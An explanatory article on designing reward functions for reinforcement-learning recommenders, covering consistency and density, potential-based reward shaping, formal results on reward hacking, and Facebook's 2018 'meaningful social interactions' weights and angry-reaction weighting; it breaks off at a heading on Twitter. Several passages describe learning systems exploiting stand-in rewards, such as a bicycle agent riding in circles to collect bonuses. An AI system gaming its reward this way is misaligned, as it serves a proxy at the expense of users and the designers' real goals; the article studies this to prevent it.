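# Designing reward functions for reinforcement learning recommenders: consistency and density

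## What the reward does in a recommender, and the two things asked of it

A recommender system is software that picks items for users, such as the next video in a feed or a podcast on a search page. Most recommenders rank items by predicting what the user will do immediately, often whether they will click. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which choices produce the highest total reward over time. To use it in a recommender, a designer has to write a reward function, a rule that turns what happens after a recommendation into a number, called the reward. The system then learns to do whatever increases that number, whether or not the designer intended it.

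*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Brafman and Heckerman, 2013) uses a hypothetical electronics shop to show why a recommender might consider a sequence of choices. The shop can suggest a video camera, with a 0.5 chance of success, or a video recorder, with a 0.6 chance. A system that maximises the next sale suggests the recorder. But camera buyers are likely to buy accessories later and recorder buyers are not, so the shop may do better over time by suggesting the camera.

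### Recommending as a sequence of decisions

The usual formal model for this is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, all present in a music feed. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a process in full.

The state is what the system knows about the user when it chooses a track, which here is her listening history, including tracks she searched for herself. The action is the track the system plays next. The transition is the rule, usually probabilistic, that leads from one state and action to the next state. In the music feed, the next state is the old history plus the new track and the listener's response, so only the response is uncertain. The reward is 1 if she likes the track and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 times the fraction of it she listened to, so it ranges from 0 to 1.1. The discount factor, γ, gives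 less weight to rewards further in the future. Matveev and colleagues set it to 0.9.

A policy is the rule by which the system picks an item in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected cumulative reward, the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a listener plays one track to the end without liking it (a reward of 0.1), likes and finishes the second (1.1), and abandons the third after a fifth of its length (0.02). The cumulative reward credited to the first recommendation is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 0.02, or about 1.11, and most of it comes from the two later tracks.

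The discount factor, γ, determines which outcomes can matter to a recommender. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, point out that only the immediate reward counts at γ = 0, and that future rewards weigh more as γ approaches 1. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, note that an earlier news system used 0.4 and an earlier shopping system used 0.9. At 0.9, a reward fifty recommendations ahead keeps about half a percent of its value. At 0.4, a reward only five recommendations ahead keeps about one percent. Neither system, then, was optimising for habits that take months to form.

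Nobody can observe the cumulative reward at the moment of choosing, so many systems learn an estimate of it, called a value function. The version that matters most here, Q(s, a), is the cumulative reward to expect from showing item a in state s and following the policy from then on. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, put the difference simply: the reward concerns what is good immediately, the value function what is good in the long run. For the best possible policy the estimates have to satisfy the Bellman equation,

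Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × the highest Q available in the next state ].

Q-learning, a common algorithm, applies this equation after each recommendation by moving its old estimate part of the way towards the right-hand side. Apart from the next state, the only new information in that update is r. If r is zero almost everywhere, the algorithm mostly adjusts its estimates to fit other estimates.

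### Goal, metric and reward

People who write about recommenders often conflate the ultimate goal, the metric and the reward, which can differ. The ultimate goal is what the designer wants, such as users who stay satisfied. The metric is the figure a company reports and uses to make decisions, such as the share of subscribers who renew. The reward is the number the learning system receives after a recommendation.

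A recommender's goal usually can't be observed directly. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), which concerns YouTube, treats it as a hidden variable that engineers can infer only from delayed, noisy and sparse signals over days or weeks. A metric can be measured, but it may not match the goal, since a subscriber can keep paying for a service she has stopped enjoying. The reward is even further removed from the goal. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) shows this gap at Pinterest by defining two objectives. The first gives a reward of 1 if the user returns and stays active within some window of time. The second, used in practice as a stand-in for the first, bases its reward on predicted actions soon after the recommendation. A stand-in reward can diverge from the goal. Netflix (2024) describes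 models that earned more of the stand-in reward but left members less satisfied in the long term.

Companies usually find out whether a change moved the metric by running an A/B test, a live experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of the system and compares the results. Chance alone produces some difference between any two groups, so the test needs enough users for a real effect to stand out. Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials*, worked out the numbers for a personalised news email, where the outcome is whether a reader clicks at least one article. Raising the odds of that by half takes 300 to 400 users per group to detect. Raising them by 30% takes 750 to 800. (By convention, "to detect" means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.)

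Retention, meaning whether users come back or keep subscribing, is much harder to change. Chou (2026), of Netflix, writes in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* that the vast majority of changes to a digital product, including new recommendation algorithms, affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect the effect. An A/B test also compares only whole policies, so even a clear result doesn't show which of a user's several hundred recommendations made the difference. The learning system needs some information about that.

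### Consistency and density

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022) set two requirements for a reward in *PrefRec*, a method that learns the reward from comparisons of user histories. The reward should be "aligned with our ultimate goal as much as possible", and it should be "sufficiently dense and instructive" to guide the system step by step. They call these consistency and instructivity. Density is a plainer name for instructivity, since reinforcement learning researchers already speak of dense and sparse rewards.

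They argue that the two requirements conflict. A designer who cares about how often users visit could give a reward only at the start or end of a session, but that signal is too sparse for the system to learn a reasonable policy, especially when sessions are long. If the designer instead rewards immediate engagement, the system optimises something other than visit frequency.

Consistency concerns how the reward and the goal rank policies. Their values need not match, because doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the strict version. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π′ gets more reward than π under one function and less under the other. If one function is a stand-in used for training and the other is the true reward, this means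 that some change of policy looks like progress in training but lowers the true reward.

Almost no pair of reward functions meets that standard. Skalse and colleagues prove, for problems with finitely many states and actions, that if the system may choose from all policies, including those that randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. A policy's cumulative reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function defines a direction in the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in the frequencies increases one cumulative reward and decreases the other. The result still holds if the system may choose only from nearly optimal policies, but not if it must choose from a finite list of policies.

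A stand-in reward that fails this definition may still be useful. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", since training may never reach a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, and they suggest ignoring disagreements that make little difference to the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) loosens the definition by taking a base policy as the reference. It requires the stand-in to correlate with the true reward under that policy, and counts the result as hacking if optimising the stand-in leaves the true reward lower than the base policy did. This seems the more useful test for a platform that already has a working recommender, and it is close to what an A/B test against the existing system checks. Consistency is therefore a matter of degree. It is the extent to which policies that earn more reward also do better on the goal, among the policies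 that training is likely to reach.

Density covers how often feedback comes, how late it comes, and how far anyone can trace it to a single item. Wang and colleagues describe all three when they call return signals "sparse, delayed, and only partially attributable". Frequency differs between signals in a music feed, which produces a listening share for every track but a return visit at most once per session.

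*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns against confusing delay with sparsity. When outcomes are delayed, actions may matter constantly but their results arrive late, whereas in a sparse problem the outcome hardly varies with the action, except in a few rare cases. Delay causes a separate problem because most methods of credit assignment, which work out which earlier action caused a later outcome, rely on closeness in time. If a user comes back the next day because of a film she saw at the start of the evening, the system may learn to repeat whatever it showed her last.

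Waiting longer doesn't solve the tracing problem either. Maystre and colleagues, who work on podcasts at Spotify, compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health.

### Clicks against return visits

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. A platform has two types of item and shows fifty items per session. Users click 30% of type A items and return after an all-A session with probability 0.50. They click 20% of type B items and return after an all-B session with probability 0.60. If a user who fails to return is gone for good, a policy with return probability p gets an average of 1/(1 − p) visits per user.

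| Policy | Clicks per session | Chance of return | Expected visits | Clicks over all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All A | 15 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 30 |
| All B | 10 | 0.60 | 2.5 | 25 |

If the goal is that users come back, B is better. A click reward ranks A first, so on this pair of policies it is inconsistent with the goal. Reinforcement learning can sometimes correct this error by adding up clicks over the user's whole future, since users who return have more chances to click. Here it doesn't. The last column shows that A still wins by 30 clicks to 25, even with no discounting. If B had brought users back with probability 0.70, its total would have been 33 and the click reward would have ranked it first.

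So why not reward the return visit? Assume that each of the fifty slots contributes equally. Going from all A to all B raises the chance of return by 0.10, so swapping a single item raises it by 0.10/50 = 0.002. To see a difference d between two proportions p₁ and p₂ at two standard errors, with n observations of each, the designer needs

d = 2 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ], which gives n = 4 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / d².

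For clicks, p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.20 and d = 0.10:

n = 4 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 148.

For return visits, take a session that is half A and half B, where the chance of return is about 0.55 whichever item fills the slot in question, and d = 0.002:

n = 4 × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.000004 = 495,000.

For the effect to reach two standard errors, clicks require about 150 observations of each type and return visits about 495,000, some 3,300 times as many. This standard is lenient, because an effect of exactly two standard errors will fall below the threshold in half of all samples. Chou's formula for an 80% chance of detection, at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, gives roughly 290 observations of each type for clicks and 970,000 for return visits.

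An observation here is one item in one slot, paired with whether the user returned. If the platform fills every slot at random, each session supplies fifty observations, and 19,800 sessions are enough. A large platform gets through that many very quickly. But a real recommender has to learn about far more than two types of item, and the answer differs between users. With a thousand types of item and a hundred kinds of user, it would need about fifty billion observations, at half a million for each combination.

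Nearly all of the difficulty comes from tracing the outcome to one item. To find out only whether a policy of all B beats a policy of all A, the designer needs 4 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 = 196 users on each side by the same formula, hardly more than the clicks needed. Spreading the effect over fifty slots divides it by 50, which multiplies the required sample by 50², or 2,500. A gap of ten percentage points is also a generous assumption. Maystre and colleagues report that even substantial, lasting changes to recommendations often disappear in the noise of a large A/B test.

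Choosing metrics for A/B tests involves a similar conflict. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) treats the choice of a short-term metric as a trade-off between sensitivity and correlation with the long-term target. Chou likewise finds that precise metrics tend to be less aligned with the outcome a company cares about.

However, a designer can sometimes make a reward denser without making it less consistent. This is possible because many reward functions lead to the same best policy and some of them get a system there faster, as Sowerby (2022) showed in small test problems in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. Sowerby also found that a reward that is nonzero in every state helps only if it is carefully designed.

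## When a denser reward leaves the goal unchanged

Adding a small bonus for a frequent event makes a sparse reward denser, but it can change which policy training favours. Suppose a platform wants return visits and gives its recommender a reward of 10 for each one. Policy X gets 12 clicks per session and a 0.5 chance of a return visit. Policy Y gets 6 clicks and a 0.6 chance. On return visits alone, Y averages 6 per session and X averages 5. If the designer adds 0.2 per click, X averages 5 + 12 × 0.2 = 7.4 and Y averages 6 + 6 × 0.2 = 7.2, so training favours X.

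With a bonus of b per click, X scores higher than Y when 5 + 12b > 6 + 6b, which means b > 1/6. A smaller bonus would leave Y ahead. But to find a safe bonus in general, the designer would need to know the click counts and return chances of every policy that training might reach.

A bicycle simulation from 1998 is the standard example of this mistake. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes its creators, Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a program for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it earned a bonus while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. Per-click bonuses may similarly favour longer sessions, since *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes. Even a bonus given only once,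 for reaching a milestone, can change which course of action earns the most reward.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

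F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving to a state with a higher potential Φ earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. The theorem is that these bonuses and penalties do not change which policy is best, whatever Φ the designer chooses.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses along a session that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, discounting each one as usual:

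[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In this telescoping sum, every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the process never ends, γᵀ goes to zero and so does the last term, provided that Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. If the process does end, the designer removes the last term by setting the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the session started and not on anything the recommender did. The returns of all policies that start there change by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

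A potential-based bonus fits the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on unhackable rewards because it changes the reward but not the ranking of policies. The ranking stays the same because a policy can't choose freely how often it visits each state. It has to enter a state as often as it leaves it, apart from the first and last visits and an adjustment for discounting. The bonus changes the reward only in directions in which this constraint prevents visit frequencies from varying.

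### The return visit again

For the platform above, the potential could be 10 times the predicted chance that the user will return, and zero once the session is over. The example below is an invented session under policy Y, with no discounting (γ = 1) to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Event | Predicted chance of return | Potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | 0.55 | 5.5 | |
| Item 1 | 0.57 | 5.7 | +0.2 |
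| Item 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Item 3 | 0.60 | 6.0 | +0.4 |
| Session ends | | 0 | −6.0 |

The bonuses add up to −5.5, as they would in any session that starts at 0.55. On average, X therefore earns 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and Y earns 6 − 5.5 = 0.5. Y still earns 1 more than X, as it did before the designer added the bonuses.

This holds even if the predictions are bad. Suppose the model's predictions track clicks rather than satisfaction, and its predicted chance of return is 0.75 by the end of a session under X. X collects 2.0 in bonuses during the session and loses 7.5 at the end, a net change of −5.5 again. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, X keeps the 2.0 and earns 7.0 in total, while Y keeps only 0.5 and earns 6.5, so the worse policy scores higher. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) analyses this condition.

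With shaping, the system gets a reward after every item. When the predictions are accurate, the last reward (10 or 0 for the return visit, minus the last potential) averages zero, and the useful information is in the changes in potential from item to item. Klassen describes the ideal case, in which the potential of each state equals its value under the best policy. All the shaped values are then zero, which makes learning easy.

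But the prediction model still needs observed return visits for training, because they are the only evidence available. The half a million observations needed to trace a return visit to one item are now needed to train the prediction model, which can at least pool data across users and items.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing further about the environment, potential-based bonuses are the only changes, apart from rescaling the reward, that are certain to preserve the best policy. Any other bonus changes the best policy in at least one environment, but not necessarily in all of them. For example, a bonus of 0.1 per click is not potential-based, but it leaves Y ahead of X. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call the converse partial because it rests on an assumption about the transitions that later work weakened.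 They also credit Porteus with an earlier version of the main theorem, from 1975.

Researchers have since found other safe forms that need extra assumptions. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes one in which the designer may add almost any bonus, provided the system subtracts all of it, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. However, *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a 2015 method for converting any bonus into potential-based form was shown in 2022 to be able to change the best policy. The researchers who found the flaw proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training, which is awkward for a recommender that keeps training for as long as it is in use.

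### What can go wrong in a working recommender

The theorem compares the exact cumulative rewards of finished policies. It doesn't cover whether or how a system learns a good policy. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested how shaping affects learning by training programs to cross small grids in which they could see only the nearby squares. In one task, a line of lava with a single gap blocked the way. Without shaping, the success rate averaged over training was 0.56. A potential based on the shortest safe path raised it to 0.84. A potential based on straight-line distance, which leads the program towards the lava, gave 0.45, which was not statistically different from the result without shaping. The theorem applies equally to both potentials. With a bonus that rewarded progress without penalizing retreat, like the one for the bicycle, none of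 20 runs learned the tasks.

The straight-line potential also raised early deaths from 22.5% to 53.3% of training episodes. All the potentials in these grids were negative, so any ending, including death, raised the potential to zero and gave an immediate bonus. The return-visit potential is positive, so ending a session immediately subtracts 5 or 6 points from the reward. A partly trained recommender might therefore learn to delay the ending, even though doing so gives the best policy no advantage.

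The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy only if all policies start from the same state, but a recommender affects the state in which its users begin their next session. If the designer treats sessions as separate episodes, a policy that makes users more likely to return starts each new session with a higher potential, so more is subtracted from its total reward. The designer can fix this by treating the gap between sessions as a state with zero potential and also giving the bonus for the step into the next session.

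The recommender also observes only part of the user's state. This alone doesn't invalidate the theorem, because the telescoping sum holds along every path, whatever the system can observe. But it may make learning harder, since the system has to learn values that contain Φ without observing everything Φ depends on. In the simpler of the two grid tasks, with the smaller field of view, the agent failed to learn in 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential and in none without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest partial observation as a possible cause but didn't test it.

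A prediction model changes each time engineers retrain it. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the theorem still holds if each bonus uses the old state's potential from when the system left it and the new state's potential from when the system reached it. This is easy to get wrong when training on stored data. Bahrpeyma warns against keeping the old state's stored potential while recomputing the new state's with a newer model. If the old model gave a user a 0.55 chance of returning and the new one gives 0.60, the system receives a bonus of 0.5 for an item that changed nothing. Recomputing both potentials with the current model avoids this error, but the learning problem then changes slightly after each update.

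When the designer cuts sessions short for training, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the return. In the grids, with 324 steps and γ = 0.99, this term was at most about 4% of the largest potential. In a recommender with γ = 0.9 and a cut-off after 20 items, it can be as much as 12%.

In the simplest form of Q-learning, which stores a separate estimate for every state and action, shaping is equivalent to starting the estimates at the potential Φ instead of at zero. This is why a good potential helps and the effect of a bad one fades with training. Most recommenders use neural networks, which only approximate the values, so the equivalence is no longer exact. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory, improved results in practice.

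### Speeding up learning or correcting the goal

Keeping the goal unchanged is desirable only if the original reward was right, and often it isn't. Suppose the platform's original reward is one point per click, so X earns 12 and Y earns 6. Adding the return-visit potential leaves X ahead by 6, however accurate the predictions are. To put Y ahead, the designer has to add a large enough reward for actual return visits. With w points per return, Y wins when 6 + 0.6w > 12 + 0.5w, or w > 60.

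Researchers use "reward shaping" both for changes that preserve the best policy and for changes that alter it, which makes it easy to claim that the theorem covers a bonus when it doesn't. Google's diversity multiplier, for instance, is meant to change which policy is best. No theorem can replace evidence that such a correction makes the reward agree better with the goal.

### Rewards that leave something out

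A corrected reward is usually still imperfect, so it matters which imperfections are safe. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that may clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe: whenever it ranks one combination strictly above another, the owner doesn't prefer the other. A reward that counts only the attic is not, since it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together. Their rule of thumb is that a designer may leave details out as long as all of them together matter less than any one detail that stays in. (In the safe case the omitted kitchen is worth exactly as much as each of the other rooms, so a tie also passes.)

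A safe simplification exists because the robot has only eight policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, some second reward ranks them differently without reversing any pair, by turning a strict preference into a tie or a tie into a strict preference. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem slightly, showing that it fails if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on one line. The frequencies of two policies always do, so when a platform compares just two, a stand-in reward that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. Designers also can't use the theorem to check whether a particular stand-in is safe.

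The 2026 paper extends the analysis to wrong models of the environment, such as an inaccurate user simulator. On large sets of policies, a wrong simulator also almost always reverses the ranking of some pair of policies, and restricting the choice to a finite list of policies no longer guarantees that a safe simulator exists.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing a reversal exists does not tell us how much harm it would do, because two rewards can be hackable whether the policy that training produces is good, bad or disastrous. Conversely, a reward can have the right optimum but slow learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that in policy-gradient training, which shifts a policy towards choices that earned more than average, a mediocre reward for a bad output can make the policy stall near that output.

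*Correlated Proxies* offers a way to use a flawed reward with some protection, by penalising a policy for moving away from the existing one. Measure the true reward and the proxy in standard deviations, and let r be their correlation under the existing policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error unrelated to it. A new policy can gain from that error only by visiting states and actions in different proportions, and then by √χ² at most, where χ² is a standard measure of how far the proportions have moved. It follows that

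true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ].

With a correlation of 0.6, the true reward is certain to improve only if the proxy gain exceeds 0.8 × √χ². If the correlation is weaker, the new policy should stay closer to the existing one. Two later proposals change the reward instead. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct the proxy until the policy that maximizes it is no worse than a reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against a set of sufficiently correlated proxies.

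### Optimising an incomplete list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, derive a more pessimistic result from stronger assumptions. In their model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the reward includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, and the system increases its reward as far as it can.

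Their example is a content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and their squares can total at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 units each of diversity and well-being.

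| Stage | Revenue, quality | Diversity, well-being | Reward | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward and the true total rise together. After the midpoint, the reward keeps rising while the true total falls and ends below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Under a further condition, the true total eventually falls below any given level. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the table, the floor at zero limits the damage.

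These assumptions don't always fit a recommender. In the model, resources move from omitted attributes to listed ones, but a better video may raise both clicks and satisfaction. The theorem also concerns optimisation carried to its limit, whereas a real team can stop at the midpoint if it can recognise it. Skalse and colleagues note that the result applies only where extra units of an attribute become less valuable or take more resources to produce. Their own theorem doesn't need this condition, but it shows only that some reversal exists.

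One remedy in the model is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in reward is a true gain. Another is to keep changing the reward so that it always lists the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the example, those are revenue and quality until the midpoint, where all four attributes add equal value per unit and the designer should stop. This second remedy works only if the system gives up an omitted attribute solely to gain a listed one, and if the designer can react faster than the system changes the world. The designer must also be able to observe the omitted attributes, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely challenging to measure.

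## Fixed weights on clicks, likes and comments: Facebook and Twitter

In practice, the incomplete list in a recommender's reward is usually a weighted sum of user actions:

r = Σ wᵢvᵢ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ measures one action, such as a like or seconds watched, and the weight wᵢ is the points the designer gives for it. The sum is dense because nearly every recommendation gets some response and each response belongs to one item. Its consistency depends on the weights, which set how much each action counts relative to the others. If a comment earns 30 points and a like earns 1, a post with four comments and no likes outranks a post with 100 likes and no comments, whatever is in the comments.

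*An Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Customized for Multi-Task Fusion* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes UnifiedRL, a system that ranks short videos in the Tencent News app (one version of the paper calls it IntegratedRL-MTF). A separate model predicts how the user will respond to each candidate video, and the reinforcement learner picks ten numbers that determine how to combine those predictions into a ranking score. These numbers can differ for every user and request, but the reward weights are fixed. The reward weights cover watching time, "valid consumption" (watching a video for more than ten seconds) and actions such as liking, sharing and saving. Liu and colleagues chose them by analysing how each action correlates with the time users spend, but don't publish the values.

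Correlation with time spent is a weak basis for a weight. Someone who spends an hour in an app has more chances to share a video than someone who spends five minutes, so sharing will correlate with time even if it does nothing to prolong a session. Even if sharing did prolong sessions, the weight would make the reward consistent with time spent, but Liu and colleagues' stated goal is user satisfaction. In a one-week A/B test, UnifiedRL raised valid consumption by 4.64% and watching time by 1.74% over an older method. Both metrics measure viewing and are terms in the reward, so the test shows that the learner is good at raising its reward, but not that users were more satisfied.

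### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed is a well-documented case of weights that went wrong. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) gave the goal as a feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a second motive in internal documents they reviewed for the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually leave.

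Facebook's answer was a points formula called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz that also draws on internal documents, says the team had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many additional posts people would write. The weights for early 2018 were as follows.

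| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Roughly, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers. Assuming a multiplier of 1 for friends, an insult of five different words from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, the same as nine likes from friends. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the research behind the weights looked limited, since the document mentions no survey questions about the content of posts or comments.

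The formula achieved some of what Facebook wanted. Hagey and Horwitz report that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. Time spent fell according to the Journal's documents but rose according to a 2019 note seen by CNN. The formula's effect on use was also uneven. In April 2018 Facebook found that the formula was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September the company was mixing in more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

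### Angry posts and the angry reaction

When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were going viral. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Peretti had a commercial interest, but an internal analysis in November, which Metz describes, found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites.

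People who wrote for the feed adapted to the formula. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. This is a party's account of its own behaviour, and the party may have wanted to blame Facebook. Still, it suggests that the formula changed the supply of posts, which the theory of reward hacking mostly leaves out. Skalse and colleagues, for example, compare policies in a fixed environment.

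The clearest evidence about a single weight comes from Facebook's angry emoji. Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced its history in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts containing misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff repeatedly proposed a lower weight for anger, but managers rejected valuing emotions differently. In 2020 the company cut all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that September it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

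Zuckerberg had once encouraged users to click "angry" to show that they disliked something. But the formula gave that click a positive weight when it should have been negative, so users who followed his advice were promoting what they disliked.

After Facebook cut the weight on angry reactions to zero, its data scientists found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and that their activity on Facebook hadn't changed. Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these effects. The same round of changes also stopped counting single-character comments, each previously worth 15 likes, so the change to anger may not account for all of the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that users' activity didn't depend on the weight Facebook had given to anger.

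The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's emphasis on anger, since every emoji had the same weight and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often. The objection holds for the feed as a whole. The Post's figures are 429 million angry reactions a week, 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points per emoji and one per like, anger would contribute about 2.1 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion, which puts anger at less than 2% of the total. But a ranking depends on differences between posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on bad posts. Comments, at up to 30 points each, were probably a larger part of the problem, and cutting the anger weight did not change their weight.

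Facebook's scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored in the hundreds, but a few reached a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it judged harmful. Halving made no practical difference to a post with a billion points, so a multiplicative penalty like this one needs a cap on the summed score it is applied to.

Facebook disputed the coverage. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's staff. A spokesman, Andy Stone, told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing since long before social media and that a ranking change was not their source. He may well be right, but a formula can favour angry posts without having caused those divisions. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, addressed the design problem more directly. He said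 that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to track and limit such exploitation.

### From a ranking formula to a reward

Facebook's software predicted how each user would respond to each post, combined the predictions using the weights and many other signals, and sorted the posts by score. This was not reinforcement learning, because the software wasn't learning a policy to maximise cumulative reward.

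The lesson carries over because a reinforcement learner with the same weighted sum as its reward would favor the same posts. With no weight on future rewards (γ = 0), and if items in the feed don't affect each other, the best policy is to show whatever has the highest expected value of Σ wᵢvᵢ, which is what ranking by the weighted predictions does. A higher γ adds later likes and comments with the same relative weights. If an angry argument brings a user back five times to reply, the later replies add to the total reward.

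One part of Facebook's formula, "downstream MSI", already looked ahead in this way. It raised a post's score if the software predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on or share it. Hagey and Horwitz report that reducing this term for posts about civic matters and health cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. An internal Facebook document proposed dropping the prediction of downstream shares for all posts, because the software for recognising civic posts missed many of them in at-risk countries.

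Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader change but, according to a staff memo, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company was using the suspect metric to decide whether to correct that same metric. Correcting a wrong weight tends to lower the score calculated with the old weights, so a rule like this blocks the most important corrections.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

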